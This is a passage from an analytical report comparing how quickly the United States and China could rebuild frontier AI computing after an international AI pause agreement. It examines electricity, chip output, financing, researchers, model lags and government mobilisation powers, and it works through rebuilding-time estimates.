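American developers who don't want to wait can build their own gas-fired power stations next to the data centre. Kauf counted 47 GW of such projects in the United States. Developers had started clearing land or building on about one-fifth of them, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's newsletter summary of the same research, gives a wider count of 70 GW of on-site power, with only 5.6 GW under construction.

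A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Gas turbines are also hard to get. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers have sold out of advanced models years ahead because few foundries can make the heat-resistant blades, according to Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*. The IEA doubts that on-site power is faster for data centres at scale, but it still expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power them by 2030, mostly in the United States.

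American companies could also put chips in friendly countries with spare power. Developers have proposed almost 10 GW of very large AI sites in the Middle East and more than 6 GW of data centres in Southeast Asia. But armed forces have already attacked data centres in conflict zones, and a host government could refuse to help an American breakout.

China also has some leverage over the American power supply. The power electronics and batteries in new data centres depend on materials from a few producers, notably China, and trade restrictions have already affected some of these materials. If the Chinese government wanted to slow an American rebuild, it could withhold power electronics and batteries, along with the rare earths that chipmakers need.

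### How fast builders have gone

Where a site has power, companies can fill it with chips in months. The four-month record that Finke cites matches Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's AI company set up inside an existing factory, using portable gas turbines to supplement a small grid connection. The record therefore measures how long it took to equip a building, which is much less than the time needed to construct one and connect it to the grid. Colossus 1 doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI's records.

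Building on empty land takes longer, though the largest sites have opened in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The twelve-month gigawatt site is still only a plan. Stargate, a $500 billion programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is more typical. According to Stewart and Cottier (2026), in *OpenAI Stargate*, it had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, with six more sites under construction, and should pass 9 GW by 2029.

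Chinese builders are probably no slower than American ones, and they are cheaper. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that the shell, power and cooling for a 400 megawatt (MW) data centre would cost about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has finished a 1 gigawatt (GW) site that uses only Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans a site of about the same size in Inner Mongolia, which could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

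### Horinger: plenty of power, few chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows that power is of little use without chips. Epoch AI reconstructed the site's history from satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Epoch inferred the June date partly from satellite images of the cooling-tower fans, which show smears of colour when the blades are turning.

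By August 2026 three AI buildings were running. They hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draw 170 MW for their computers and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI reported in November that they have 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 holds more than a million H100-equivalents.

Electricity doesn't explain the gap well, since 170 MW is tiny beside the generating capacity China adds each year. Land isn't short either, as one unconfirmed report says the campus will grow to as many as 50 buildings. But Huawei's entire chip output this year would fill only about eleven sites the size of Horinger. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, as it has since August 2024, Horinger will then have only 2% or 3% of that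 site's capacity.

Horinger is only one site and may not be typical. Z.ai's site is several times bigger in power, but Z.ai has switched on only part of it so far, and chip supply may be one reason. If its chips use as much power per unit of computing as Horinger's, a full gigawatt site would hold around 400,000 H100-equivalents, or more than five months of Huawei's total production.

### What weaker chips cost in electricity

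Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, also needs about three times as much electricity as a recent Nvidia rack would for the same computing. Its 170 MW works out to about 2.1 kilowatts (kW) for each of its 81,000 H100-equivalents. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024, holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kW. Each chip has roughly two and a half times the rated computing power of an H100, so the rack provides about 180 H100-equivalents at around 0.7 kW each.

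This fits the known pace of chip design. The computing per watt of the best AI chips has risen by 30% to 40% a year, according to the IEA. At that rate, a company three to four years behind, as Epoch thinks Huawei is, would need 2.2 to 3.8 times as much power for the same computing.

| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 0.7 kW | 0.7 GW |
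| Horinger in 2026 (Ascend 910B and 910C) | 2.1 kW | 2.1 GW |
| Horinger's Building 6 (Ascend 950DT, due in 2028) | about 3.6 kW | about 3.6 GW |

The last row comes from the difference between Epoch's projections before and after that building opens. The newer chip looks worse partly because H100-equivalents don't measure its much faster memory, so it probably wastes less power in practice than the table implies. None of these figures includes cooling.

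The difference in chip efficiency is enough to offset the advantage of China's larger grid. If each government diverted 1% of its country's electricity to AI, China would have about 11 GW and the United States about 5 GW. The Chinese power would run a little over 5 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's rate, while the American power would run about 7 million at the Blackwell rate. To run more than the United States, China would have to divert a larger share or build new supply faster, and it could do both.

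### When electricity decides the race

The amount of computing a country can run is the smaller of two numbers: the computing power of its chips, and its available power divided by the power each unit of computing needs. At any moment, increasing the larger number doesn't help.

If an agreement ended and each country could connect 5 GW for new AI chips within a year, the United States could power about 7 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make about 23 million this year, so even after sales to other countries, millions of chips would probably sit in warehouses for lack of electricity. China could power about 2.4 million, but Huawei will make only 880,000, which need less than 2 GW. Doubling the electricity supply would double the number of chips the United States could run, but would not let China run any more.

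At present, electricity limits the United States and chips limit China. The United States would still be far ahead in this example, by 7 million to 0.88 million. Power shortages alone would erase that lead only if the country connected less than about 0.6 GW in a year, which is hardly plausible with so many sites already under way. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum discussion of Huawei's linked systems, likewise thought China had the researchers, money and construction ability to build large training systems quickly, "if only they had the chips".

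Chinese chip production could grow enough to change this. In Epoch's scenario most favourable to China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At Horinger's rate, those would need 25 to 38 GW, several times what the United States would need for the same computing. Even China might struggle to connect that much power in one year. Its advantage in power would matter most if Huawei made several million H100-equivalents a year while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

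Another commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it might have its own EUV machines by then and wouldn't face American power shortages. But the IEA expects the physical limits on data centres to start easing after 2030. The commenter's forecast also depends on American AI continuing to grow. Under an agreement, demand from data centres would level off while utilities kept building power lines and manufacturers delivered the turbines already on order. Ten years of limits would probably shrink both the American disadvantage in power and China's disadvantage in chips.

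The speed of rebuilding depends a lot on what happens to the sites in the meantime. By late 2025, companies had taken delivery of about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If 72% of those were in the United States, the US chips would need almost 8 GW even at Blackwell's efficiency. If the chips went into storage but the sites kept their grid connections, the owners could plug the chips back in without joining a queue. If utilities had promised that power to factories or homes, the owners might wait years for a new connection, even with the chips ready.

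Old buildings might also not suit new chips. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027, according to the IEA. Owners can't easily change a building's cooling after construction, so a site built in 2026 could house the chips it was designed for, but probably not a denser generation that appeared during the agreement. Both countries would then need new buildings, and China could probably connect them sooner.

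## Which country could mobilise money, people and firms faster?

The United States could raise far more money than China, and more of the world's leading researchers work there. China's government has wider powers to direct companies. Both American strengths could shrink during a long agreement, because private investors want a return and many of its researchers come from China.

### What each country spends

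In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright add up the plans of 13 Chinese firms and expect them to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and about $193 billion in 2027. They put American data-centre investment this year at around $800 billion.

Goldman Sachs counts fewer firms and gets a similar ratio. Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* reports that the bank expects five big American companies to invest more than $750 billion this year and four big Chinese ones about $100 billion. Goldman thinks the spending gap exaggerates the difference in capacity, because construction costs less in China and the government pays for much of it. By mid-2025 China had 60% as much total data-centre capacity as the United States, but the American lead in AI computing is still about seven to one.

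| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | about $800 billion | about $139 billion |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Annual revenue from AI models, mid-2026 | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $10.7 billion (all Chinese models) |
| Free cash flow of the largest cloud firms, 2025 | $191 billion (five firms) | about $25 billion (three firms) |
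| The same, first half of 2026 | $14 billion | about −$2 billion |

The private investment figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). They leave out much of what the Chinese state invests.

American developers also earn about ten times as much as Chinese ones. Epoch AI put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It estimates that six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% of that total. Rhodium's figure for all Chinese models is almost the same, at $10.7 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

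Neither country's AI industry earns enough to cover its spending yet. Rhodium calculates that the revenue of Chinese AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending. By the same calculation, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic covers about 13% of American spending, though this leaves out what Google and others earn from AI.

### Who would keep paying during an agreement

American cloud companies can no longer fund the expansion from their profits alone. Free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) almost disappeared at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in the first half of 2026. They borrowed a net $163 billion in those six months, mostly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. The credit-rating agency Moody's counts another $1.2 trillion in leases at six American providers, including some leases that haven't started, according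 to Caixin Global (2026).

AI companies owe interest and rent whether or not their chips are running. If an agreement only stopped training, customers would keep paying for existing models, and American companies would have more of this income to cover their costs than their Chinese rivals. If the agreement required chips to be stored or destroyed, most of the income would stop too, and some owners would probably go bankrupt unless the government compensated them. Investors who had lost money this way might be slow to fund a second build-out. A frightened US government could guarantee investors' loans or buy the chips itself, but Congress would first have to approve the spending.

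China may have this problem too, despite its state funding. According to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, a Chinese commentator named Cheng argues that policy banks, industry funds and government funds supply the "patient capital" that AI needs and markets don't provide. Analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC made a milder version of the point in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026), saying that state and private investors expect different returns and will wait different lengths of time for them.

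China's central and local governments invest in AI companies through guidance funds, which steer public capital into favoured industries, and state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Caixin reported that state-backed funds and the national social security fund might join a round valuing DeepSeek at about 300 billion yuan (roughly $45 billion), and that foreigners couldn't take part.

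But Chinese AI labs also depend on markets. Tian and Wright think continued expansion in China probably depends on the stock market. They expect even more aggressive state investment to go mainly to chips, not to companies developing frontier models. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from the German research institute MERICS, describes the same priorities in 2025, with the heaviest state support going to semiconductors. Recent fundraising fits Tian and Wright's view. By October Chinese companies were raising more than $50 billion, including $10.2 billion from new Alibaba shares and a $29.6 billion loan to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026).

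Analysts disagree about which country's companies could better withstand a slump. Jefferies, an investment bank, thinks American cloud firms run the greater risk because they have to earn back their spending by selling computing and access to models. Tencent and Alibaba can also earn it back inside their own businesses, for example through better-targeted advertising and shopping recommendations. Rhodium is less confident in the Chinese firms because those businesses depend on Chinese households, whose spending is slowing. Wright told the *New York Times* that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than American export controls.

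A ten-year agreement would probably deprive frontier labs in both countries of private money, while Chinese chipmakers continued to receive state money. The state funding is modest by current standards. China plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, or about $60 billion a year. American spending would have to fall by more than 90% from this year's level for that plan alone to match it. A deep agreement might well cause such a fall, but a training halt probably wouldn't.

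Extra money would do little for China in a race that began tomorrow, because the country would run out of chips to buy long before it ran out of money. If every Chinese site cost as much per unit of computing as Huawei's site at Horinger, installing all the chips Huawei will make this year would cost about $70 billion, half of what the 13 firms plan to spend.

### Where the researchers are

The best-known count of leading AI researchers comes from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. It sampled 675 researchers with papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, which took about a fifth of submissions that year. The Institute used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. By that measure, Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent, and most of them worked for American companies and universities.

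The Carnegie Endowment (2025) then traced the 100 Chinese researchers in the sample who had been at American institutions. About 87% were still in the United States in 2025. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) took this as evidence of how much the American industry still relies on Chinese engineers. However, the result is weak evidence about younger researchers, because the researchers traced had already built careers in the United States when China's AI companies began to compete seriously for staff.

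China now trains many of its own AI researchers. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, however long they had stayed. A sample of DeepSeek researchers contains few people who stayed abroad, so it can't show how many Chinese researchers return. But it shows that a Chinese company can build a model close to the frontier largely with researchers who had never worked or studied abroad.

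The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States each year has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This implies that about half of the total fall came in that year. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

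Visa rules are probably part of the explanation. According to crypto.news, the index cites limits on the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, as one cause. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for many new applications. China has its own restrictions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid trips to the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal secrets.

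Jobs in China have improved as well. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the Carnegie study, said in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years earlier people had to go to the United States to do the best AI research, but that China now offered many chances to do leading work. Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, left to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. A doctoral student in Texas guessed that 70% of the AI researchers in their circle stayed in the United States and 30% went back to China.

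The 100 researchers whom Carnegie traced made up about one in seven of the 2019 sample. In a race to rebuild, the American government might bar Chinese citizens from the most sensitive laboratories, and the Chinese government might press them to come home. Either step would deprive the United States of experienced people. China is less exposed to such losses because far fewer Americans work there.

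### How quickly skills would fade

Nobody has measured how fast a team forgets how to train a frontier model, because no leading company has stopped for long. But teams in other fields have lost skills after work stopped. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, in 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, its engineers took years to work out the process again. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records and that almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left.

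AI would probably suffer less at first. Companies keep their code, data and detailed logs of earlier training runs. Practical skill is most at risk, such as knowing why a run on 100,000 chips has started to fail and what to try next. Engineers would keep some of that skill if an agreement let existing models go on serving customers, because that work also needs large clusters of chips. They would lose more if the chips went into storage.

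Staff would also leave. Caixin reports that DeepSeek raised money partly to offer its employees shares when rival companies were going public. Shares in a company that can't train better models would give staff little reason to stay. For the first few years, a government could find the people who had left and hire them back. After ten years, some would have retired, and younger researchers would never have trained a frontier model.

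Governments can pay to slow the loss of skilled people. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, yet it has kept weapons designers employed on simulations and maintenance. China could similarly keep AI researchers employed in state laboratories without having to persuade private investors. It also relies less than the United States on immigration to replace those who leave. A long agreement would therefore probably shrink the American advantage in people, even if the treaty treated both countries identically.

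### When AI does the research

All of this matters less if AI can replace the researchers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the AI evaluation organisation METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

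Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If AI did the other 12% instantly and made nothing else faster, the whole job would take 88% as long, a speed-up of about 14%. AI surely helps with the remaining 88% too, so the true figure should be higher, but a company can still automate a good deal of work without doubling its pace.

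The two findings are compatible because they come from different companies and use different measures. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, has since said that AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The likeliest interpretation is that AI now noticeably speeds up frontier research in some places, but skilled people still determine much of the result.

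If AI takes over more of the research, the United States would gain at first. Research would then depend on how many AI researchers a country could run, which depends on its chips. American models are also better, so each AI researcher would do better work. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, suspects that this process is already helping American companies pull away again.

Stored model weights do not degrade over time, as people's skills do. A state that had saved the weights of its best model could put thousands of copies to work on the day an agreement ended, if it still had chips to run them. The copies would help little if most chips had been destroyed under the agreement, because research and training would compete for the few that remained. Human researchers would then matter more, and China's supply of them would be a bigger advantage.

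### The gap between the best models today

On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the American frontier by one public measure. For *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when an American model had first matched each model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

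This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. The lag counts only models the public can use, and American companies may have had equally good ones in private for longer.

Tests that are harder to prepare for give longer lags:

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | December 2026 |
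| Epoch AI's cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| US government tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | April 2026 |
| Epoch AI's general index | Average of leading models since 2023 | 7 months (from 4 to 14) | to late 2025 |

The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI, whose cyber result appeared in its *Leading AI companies*. The government tests come from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose method treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities that best fitted all the results, then looked for the American model of equal ability.

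CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. DeepSeek's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The tests DeepSeek chose had put its model only about two months behind, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that developers had never seen. Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell from fourth in the world to twelfth when Artificial Analysis added harder and less public tests to its main index in October, scoring 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Qi. In a British and American government test of hacking ability in July, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the best American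 models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

A fair estimate of the gap is therefore three to eight months, probably in the upper half of that range for the difficult technical work that AI research needs. The gap may soon widen. Since the United States restricted Chinese rental of chips abroad in November, Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If each new Moonshot model were two months behind the best American models at release, the company's average lag would be five months with a six-month cycle and eight with a yearly one. Releases from other Chinese companies would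 offset part of that increase.

These lags come from a period of open competition, when Chinese developers could learn from recent American work. After an agreement, each country would start from the models it had kept, so the gap would depend on the agreement's terms and on what each had learned in the meantime.

### What governments can order firms to do

The US government can stop an AI company quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's order on the subject disclaims any licensing requirement.

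Making companies build something is harder. The main American tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and decide where scarce materials go. President Trump used it in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. The act also gives competing firms a defence against antitrust claims if they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, which would help if Google and Microsoft had to pool their chips. But the act does not let the president assign researchers to a laboratory, Congress has to renew it every few years, and companies could challenge an order in court.

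China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further, allowing the state to requisition civilian property and require most adults of working age to serve once the national legislature's standing committee has declared a mobilisation. The state also owns the main grid companies, so it could direct electricity to a chosen site. Beijing would rarely need the mobilisation law, since few large Chinese companies would openly refuse a request from the Communist Party.

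Beijing's requests to firms, when not backed by an order, have had mixed success. In May 2026 ByteDance raised its planned investment for the year by at least 25% and gave a larger share to Chinese chips, partly in response to Beijing's call (Feng 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). But Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance still had large budgets for Nvidia chips and services in 2027. They began to move part of that money to Chinese suppliers only after the American rule of November, and Tencent was considering moving as much as half. Executives and analysts expect the switch to slow the development of new models. An order from Beijing could complete the switch, but it wouldn't improve the Chinese chips or their software.

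The power to pool chips would also help China less than it seems, because the American stock is so much larger. An American laboratory would need only about 14% of American chips to match a Chinese one that had every chip in China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a president who wanted to pool American chips would also have to deal with only a few companies.

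The balance would shift toward China if an agreement had destroyed the chips or closed the fabs. The US government would have to persuade companies and lenders to rebuild an industry that another treaty might shut down. The Chinese government could order state banks to lend and chipmakers to start work, even if they expected no profit.

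## Taken together, who would rebuild faster, and after which kind of deal?

The United States would probably rebuild faster after any deal that left chip factories running, as long as Taiwan and South Korea kept supplying it. The size of its lead would depend mostly on how much computing the countries needed to rebuild. If they needed little, or if the agreement had lasted a long time, they might finish within months of each other. If the deal had closed the chip factories too, China might finish first, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

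### A formula for rebuilding time

Suppose a country needs G H100-equivalents to regain some level of AI. It has S of them left when the agreement ends, and after a start-up delay of L months its suppliers deliver r more each month. (In the earlier sum about response windows, L stood for the shortest decisive lead. Here it is only the delay.) The number of months the country needs is

T = L + (G − S) / r

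If S is already larger than G, the country needs no new chips, and T is the time it takes to restart the old ones. Chips are no use without power and trained staff, so a planner would have to estimate how long each of the three would take and use the longest time. For both countries, T covers only the time until the computing is ready, not the time needed to train the model afterward.

Suppose both countries had destroyed all their AI chips under an agreement, leaving the fabs idle but intact. Both then restart at their 2026 output, using the earlier estimates for Nvidia and Huawei. TSMC needs three months to finish a first batch of chips, and SMIC needs eight.

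| | United States (Nvidia) | China (Huawei) |
|---|---|---|
| Output in H100-equivalents | 23 million a year, or 1.9 million a month | 880,000 a year, or 73,000 a month |
| Start-up delay | 3 months | 8 months |
| Time to reach 500,000 | 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 months | 8 + 6.8 = about 15 months |
| Time to reach 5 million | 3 + 2.6 = 5.6 months | 8 + 68 = about 76 months |

The smaller target is about the size of the largest single data centre in late 2025, based on Epoch AI's figure of 300,000 H100-equivalents for June 2025 and a doubling every seven months. The larger target is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined at the end of 2025, which an Epoch AI researcher guesses was under 4 million H100-equivalents.

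In this example, China finishes later than the United States by five months, plus about 13 months for every million H100-equivalents in the target. The gap therefore depends heavily on the size of the target, which nobody knows. Better algorithms found during an agreement would lower the target and bring the gap closer to five months. A target of 50 million would take China more than 50 years, but that figure mainly reflects the assumption of constant output, which is unreasonable over such a long period.

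### What the figures leave out

The estimate of 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month is based on the United States getting all of Nvidia's chips and none from other suppliers. Neither is true, but the two errors nearly cancel. The United States got 78% of the world's new AI computing in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the Taiwanese site Yam News. If it also got 78% of Nvidia's chips, plus all of Google's at the recent rate of 2 million H100-equivalents a quarter, it would receive about 2.2 million a month. It would then reach the larger target in 5.3 months instead of 5.6.

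Growth matters much more, at least for China. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. If Huawei's output grew 2.5 times a year from its 2026 level, China would reach 5 million H100-equivalents in about 32 months, rather than the 76 it would take at constant output. But Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 using only Chinese memory is around 1 million, barely more than this year's total, so constant output may be a reasonable assumption for the next two years and a poor one after that.

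The 2026 figure for Huawei overstates what China could produce without foreign memory. Only about 990,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use memory that Chinese companies could have made, and each of those has about half the computing power of an H100. If Huawei could make only those chips, it would produce about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, and China would need 20 months to reach the smaller target and more than ten years to reach the larger one.

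The start-up delay assumed for the United States may be too short. Epoch allows five months to get from a new memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip. If Korean memory took as long and nobody had kept any in stock, American rebuilding times would rise by two months. This would hardly matter for the larger target, but it would shrink the American lead on the smaller one.

### The four depths compared

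The example assumes a deal under which no chips survive, but other deals are possible. The table covers the four depths of limits, from shallow to deep.

| What the deal took away | What sets the pace | Faster rebuilder | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped | Moving working chips back to training and reassembling teams | United States | Very likely for a target of several million; close to a tie for 500,000 |
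| Chips stored | Reinstalling chips at sites that still have power | United States | Likely if the sites kept their grid connections; uncertain for a small target if they lost them |
| Chips destroyed, fabs intact | Monthly chip output | United States | Very likely while Taiwan and South Korea supply it; unlikely if they stop |
| Fabs closed or dismantled | Factories, machines and trained staff | Uncertain, perhaps China | Little confidence either way |

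In the first two rows, the United States would mostly restart chips it already had. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to the same Epoch researcher, and perhaps 16 million were running. At its 72% share, the United States would have had about 14 million, nearly three times the larger target. China probably has around 3 million today, counting this year's Huawei chips. It would need another 2 million to reach that target, which would take about three years at this year's rate.

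For the smaller target, though, China's 3 million chips are already six times what it needs. Both countries would only have to restart chips, and which one rebuilt first might depend on which government could gather its chips and engineers sooner. Harithas had this situation in mind in the CSIS paper when he argued that concentrated computing matters more than national totals.

The estimate of China's stock could easily be wrong. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is roughly 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents, depending on how old the chips are, while Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025. Some of the difference is probably due to chips that arrived this year. At the high end, China would have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents and would reach the larger target in a little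 over a year instead of three.

Under a storage deal, the ratio of American to Chinese computing could also change over time if both countries keep making chips and storing them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI computing will rise from about 11% to about 15% by 2031. It measures the share in gigawatts, which overstates China's computing because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. So a storage deal that began in 2031 would probably favour the United States almost as clearly as one that began now.

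If the chips are gone, the pace of rebuilding depends on new chip output, and the worked example applies. That example assumes data centres are ready to house the new chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to its first running chips. The 147-megawatt first phase of Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 months.

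Those times would account for most of the wait for the smaller target if the old sites had lost their power supply. The United States would need about 350 megawatts for 500,000 H100-equivalents and could have the chips in about three months, but it would wait one to two years for the buildings. China, whose chips are less efficient, would need about 1 gigawatt and would wait 15 months for the chips. Huawei's first building at Horinger took about 20 months from land clearing, so China would finish in perhaps a year and a half to two years, roughly the same time as the United States. If its old sites still had power, the United States would finish about a year before China.

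For 5 million H100-equivalents, construction time hardly affects which country would rebuild first. Even if the United States took three years to put up the buildings, China would still be waiting for chips.

### When the factories are closed too

If an agreement closed fabs, both countries could wait years for the first new chip. The American lead in chip output would not help until then, so construction and general industry would matter more.

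China has several advantages here. Rhodium Group calls it the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency across the whole chain, from raw materials to applications. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. In 2025 it also made 40% of the world's legacy chips, the older types used in cars, machines and power supplies, and Rhodium expects its share to reach about half by 2030. An AI treaty would be unlikely to close the plants that make these chips. Engineers could convert some of the newer plants to make AI chips, because they use the same type of lithography machine that SMIC uses for that purpose. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) judges self-sufficiency unrealistic for the American chip industry.

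The main argument on the other side is that China depends on foreign chipmaking machines. Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of the Chinese market for this equipment, according to Rhodium. If inspectors had dismantled the fabs, China would have to replace the machines while American, Dutch and Japanese makers refused to sell to it. A bill now before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop even servicing the machines already in Chinese fabs. Dismantling fabs would therefore probably hurt China more than closing them with the equipment left inside, because closed fabs could restart without new machines.

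If China got its fabs running a year before the American side, and each side then produced at its 2026 rate, China would be first to reach any target below about 900,000 H100-equivalents. For larger targets, the American side's higher output would make up for the lost year. Assuming full output from the first day is generous to both sides, since new fabs take a long time to reach it, but the comparison suggests that faster construction alone would put China ahead only for fairly small targets.

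### If Taiwan's supply stopped

The same formula shows how much of its supply the United States could lose without falling behind China. Suppose a war or blockade stopped Taiwanese production just after the chips had been destroyed, and Huawei carried on as before. The second assumption roughly matches *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum post which argues that a war would end everyone's access to Taiwan's chips, while Chinese production would be hard to cut off without bombing the fabs.

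| Case | Months to 500,000: US / China | Months to 5 million: US / China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Huawei at 2026 output | 3.3 / 15 | 5.6 / 76 |
| American supply falls to 5% of Nvidia's output | 8 / 15 | 55 / 76 |
| American supply falls to 1% | 29 / 15 | 264 / 76 |

The United States would stay ahead on both targets if it kept about 4% of Nvidia's current output, or some 240,000 chips a year. About 2.5% would be enough for the smaller target. A silicon wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size, and a Blackwell chip uses two, so making 240,000 chips would take little more than 10,000 wafers even if many dies were faulty. TSMC's first fab in Arizona could probably make that many wafers in a month or two.

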